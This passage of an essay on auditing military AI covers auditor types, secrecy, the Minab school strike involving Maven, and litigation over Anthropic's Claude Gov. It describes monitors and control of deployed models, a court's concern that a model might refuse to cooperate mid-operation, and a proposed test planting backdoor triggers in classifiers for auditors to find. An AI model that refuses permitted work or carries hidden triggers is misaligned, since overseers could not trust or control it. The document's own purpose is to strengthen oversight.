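Verma and colleagues compare internal auditors, who work for the organisation they examine, with external ones. Internal auditors can correct faults early, but their findings rarely leave the organisation and outsiders don't regard them as independent. External auditors are more credible, but if they arrive only after a system is in use, the harm may spread before anyone acts on what they find. In an army, the choice is wider:

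| Auditor | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders | They can see everything and stop using the system today | They would be judging their own strikes |
| Inspectors general | They have clearance and work outside the chain of command | They depend on the government for their posts and budgets |
| Parliaments | They control the money and can question ministers | They have few technical staff and limited access to secrets |
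| Courts | They can order people to testify and hand over documents | They wait for someone to sue and often defer on national security |
| Allies | They have cleared experts and may use the same software | They may need the partner's goodwill more than the truth |
| Outside laboratories | They have the skills to test a model | They need clearance and may hope for future contracts |

The auditors have different weaknesses, so several working together could do what none could do alone. A cleared laboratory could test the classifier for an inspector general, who would add evidence from logs and interviews and send the full report to a parliamentary committee. Allies have a growing interest in taking part because a fault in shared software could affect several armies. Wei and Shu note that NATO has acquired the Maven Smart System.

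### What secrecy has to protect

Some secrecy is justified. If an army announced that its classifier misses launchers at dusk, the enemy would move its launchers then. A list of the decoys that had fooled the classifier in tests would help the enemy even more.

But the enemy can also learn by watching which vehicles the army attacks and which it leaves alone. After a few months, the enemy may know about the dusk problem while the army's national parliament does not, in which case secrecy mainly protects the people responsible for the fault.

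Much of what the public needs to know would be of little use to an enemy. An army could publish how many strikes the auditors sampled, how many had incomplete records, whether the error rate stayed within the limit a named official had signed off on, and how many faults remained uncorrected after six months. Details of specific faults, such as a system's poor performance at dusk, would stay in a sealed report.

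Trade secrets are easier to protect than military ones, because the contractor mostly fears its competitors. The auditor can work on the army's premises, take no copies and agree in writing not to work for a rival. A foreign auditor is a harder case, judging by Türkiye's statement in Geneva against any duty to share source code or training data.

The government that grants an auditor's security clearance can usually revoke it, and an auditor who discovers something alarming may not be allowed to tell outsiders. The report can then stay secret until it no longer matters. To reduce these risks, the law could give auditors fixed terms, require that each report go to legislators and the minister on the same day, and set a date for reconsidering its secrecy. Auditors could also publish a cryptographic hash of each report, so that anyone who later received the report could check that it had not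 been replaced with a milder one.

### New American records and a missing British one

The Pentagon's instruction on AI-assisted software, which its chief information officer signed on 31 August, requires some of these records. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that the list of models, versions and significant datasets will go into a package of evidence similar to a software bill of materials (a list of a program's components). Developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person has to approve any AI-generated change to a function that affects safety or security.

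These rules cover AI that helps write or test software, so the list would not include the drone footage, the score or the officer's decision. Another part of the instruction is more relevant to the strike. According to Harper, Pentagon organisations must set risk requirements for each AI-enabled capability, check its performance before deployment and monitor it in use. An auditor could ask for the results, but would still need the log of the individual strike.

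Britain provided an example of missing records in November. The Ministry of Defence has no central way of tracking where staff used AI in policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify the AI-generated information, according to its answer to a freedom-of-information request reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026).

The November disclosure does not show that the ministry lacks records of AI in targeting. Policy papers do not kill anyone directly, and JSP 936 does not cover common office assistants. But if an official discovered that an assistant had invented a legal reference in one paper, nobody would have a list of the other papers to check. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, argues more broadly that secrecy, dependence on private contractors and weak safeguards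 raise concerns about human control. The disclosure supports the part of that argument about record-keeping, but it is not evidence about the control of weapons.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which adds that Pentagon investigators reportedly put the number of children killed at 123.

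The Pentagon began an inquiry in March. In July The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report of delays, and the findings were still unpublished in September. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from a Bloomberg report that month, which relied on unnamed officials and which several newspapers summarised. The claims about AI therefore rest on evidence of very different quality:

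| Claim | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| An American missile hit the school | Weapons analysts identified the fragments as a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have | Established |
| The site had looked like a school for years | Commercial satellite images from 2017 and 2018 show walls, a football pitch and play markings | Established |
| American forces used AI to process targets in the campaign | The commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said so, and added that people made the final decisions | Established for the campaign in general |
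| An analyst noticed the change in 2019, but the note never reached the targeting database | Unnamed officials | Reported, without published documents |
| Some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old intelligence | Unnamed officials | Reported, without published documents |
| Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself | None in the published accounts | Not shown |

Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that the analyst entered the observations in a system not linked to the main targeting database. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* stresses that the reporting does not establish that AI decided to attack a school. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing indicates its software was at fault.

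If the officials are right, a truthful explanation of Maven's output might not have saved anyone. The software could have accurately reported that it listed the site because the database recorded a Revolutionary Guard base there. Even a perfect log of the strike would contain only the data the targeting system used. An auditor would have found the 2019 note only by searching a system nobody had consulted, so auditors need access to more than the software and its log.

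The log would help assess the claim about overreliance. It could show whether Maven displayed the age of the intelligence, whether anybody opened the satellite pictures, and how long they spent. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people worked at once and had prepared some targets earlier, so only the times in the log, not this average, could show how long anyone spent on the school.

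Auditors might have found the gap before the war by asking whose job it was to check for old intelligence. Palantir did not consider it the company's job, and some staff apparently thought the software was doing it. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, no one from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, whose staff had been cut, reviewed the site. Auditors could also have put an outdated entry into a training copy of the database to see whether anyone caught it.

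Palantir has since added tools to Maven that look for inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence, and a person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some. This suggests such a check was technically possible, though it might not have caught the error at Minab.

A UN-backed mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and in a second strike. Its report is not binding, and the White House dismissed it. The finding concerns the attacks themselves, so it does not settle what part the software played.

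### Anthropic, the Pentagon and who can look inside

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses", and Anthropic would not give up those two limits. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Hegseth then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which shuts it out of defence contracts.

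The lawsuits that followed have put unusual detail about control of a military model on the public record. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists several undisputed facts about Claude Gov, the version for national security users:

- Anthropic has no backdoor access to the model once it is in a national security system.
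- The limits on use are only contractual, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them.
- Anthropic cannot see directly how the Pentagon uses the model.
- A monitor records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot change what the model does.

Anthropic therefore could not have found out from the system whether an officer had broken its terms. Anthropic knows how it trained Claude and where the model tends to fail, while the Pentagon knows what it asked Claude to do and how it used the answers. A full audit would need both kinds of knowledge. If the two sides are suing each other, only an outsider with access to both sides could easily combine what they know.

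On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. By then the government had stopped relying on the claim of backdoor access and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, in a case about a parallel designation under another law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the majority considered it enough that the Pentagon reasonably feared a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and so cause deaths, even if there was no hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought this law did require malice.

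The majority also relied on what Anthropic might be able to change. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to Anthropic, reports that the court found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes one judge at the May hearing calling the model "still unpredictable" and another calling it "a fundamental black box".

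Both descriptions fit every large language model, including those of the suppliers that accepted the Pentagon's terms. If opacity is the danger, excluding one company does little to reduce it. The Pentagon would do better to test every supplier's model for refusals and sudden changes before relying on it, and to log the requests it refuses.

The case is not over, because Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed decisions in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The full court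 appears not to have ruled on the request by early December, so the September ruling stands for now.

MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials have backed the request, arguing that the ruling could discourage companies from adding safeguards. The ruling could also make audits harder, because suppliers are often the first to know how their models fail, and a supplier that might lose all its defence business after calling a use unsafe has a reason to keep its doubts to itself.

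### Fixed versions and slow repairs

President Trump's June memorandum bans suppliers from changing AI systems without the government's approval. This helps auditors because the version they test stays in use until the government approves a change, and an investigator can replay a strike without wondering whether the supplier has since altered the model. It also addresses part of the appeals court's concern about updates, since a supplier cannot quietly change how the model behaves if the Pentagon alone decides when to install a new version.

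The same rule can delay repairs. Suppose the contractor discovers a fault in the drones' classifier that causes it to wrongly flag 20 more vehicles a day as launchers. If officers miss one in ten of these errors, they will approve two more wrong strikes a day, or 20 if the corrected version takes ten days to approve. Skipping the approval would also be risky, because a hurried correction can introduce faults that nobody has looked for.

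The army can avoid much of this harm if the ban applies only to changes and the contractor must report serious faults at once. The army could then immediately suspend the classifier or return to an older approved version without the fault. It could also agree on the tests for a new version in advance, so that approval takes a day or two.

Wei and Shu want states to go further and treat commercial models as replaceable parts. The state would own the software around them, including the logs, the rules on use and the final approval. This would protect an army from a supplier that changes or withdraws its model. But the army would then control all the records of its own strikes, so to protect the public, at least the hashes would still have to go to somebody else.

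### Planting faults for auditors to find

An army could test how much access auditors need by preparing 40 copies of the launcher classifier, each with a set of logs, and planting a fault in 20 of them. Some faulty copies would depend on wheel ruts or respond to a secret pattern of tape, while others would have an altered time or a missing strike in their logs. Three teams of cleared auditors would examine all 40 without knowing which had faults. All three teams would have the logs and could send pictures to the classifier. The second team would also have the parameters, and the third would have the parameters, training data and design papers.

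If the first team found nearly as many faults as the third, contractors could keep their parameters and data secret. If only the third team found the shortcuts, an army could not properly audit a classifier it had bought without the right to see the training data.

A second test would measure the danger of publishing results. The auditors would write a short public summary and give it to one of two groups trying to fool the classifier. If both groups succeeded equally often, the army would have no good reason to keep the summary secret. If the group with the summary did much better, the auditors would have to find out which details had helped and move them to the sealed report.

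The army could check its real records at the same time. An inspector general would pick 59 past strikes at random and try to reconstruct each one from the logs. If all 59 records were complete, the inspector could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one strike in 20 had an incomplete record. The inspector, not the unit, would have to choose the strikes from a list that accounted for every missile used.

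These tests would show whether auditors can find faults, but a government might still ignore what they find. A parliament could check this by counting how many of the reported faults the army had corrected within six months and how often it had suspended a system that failed.
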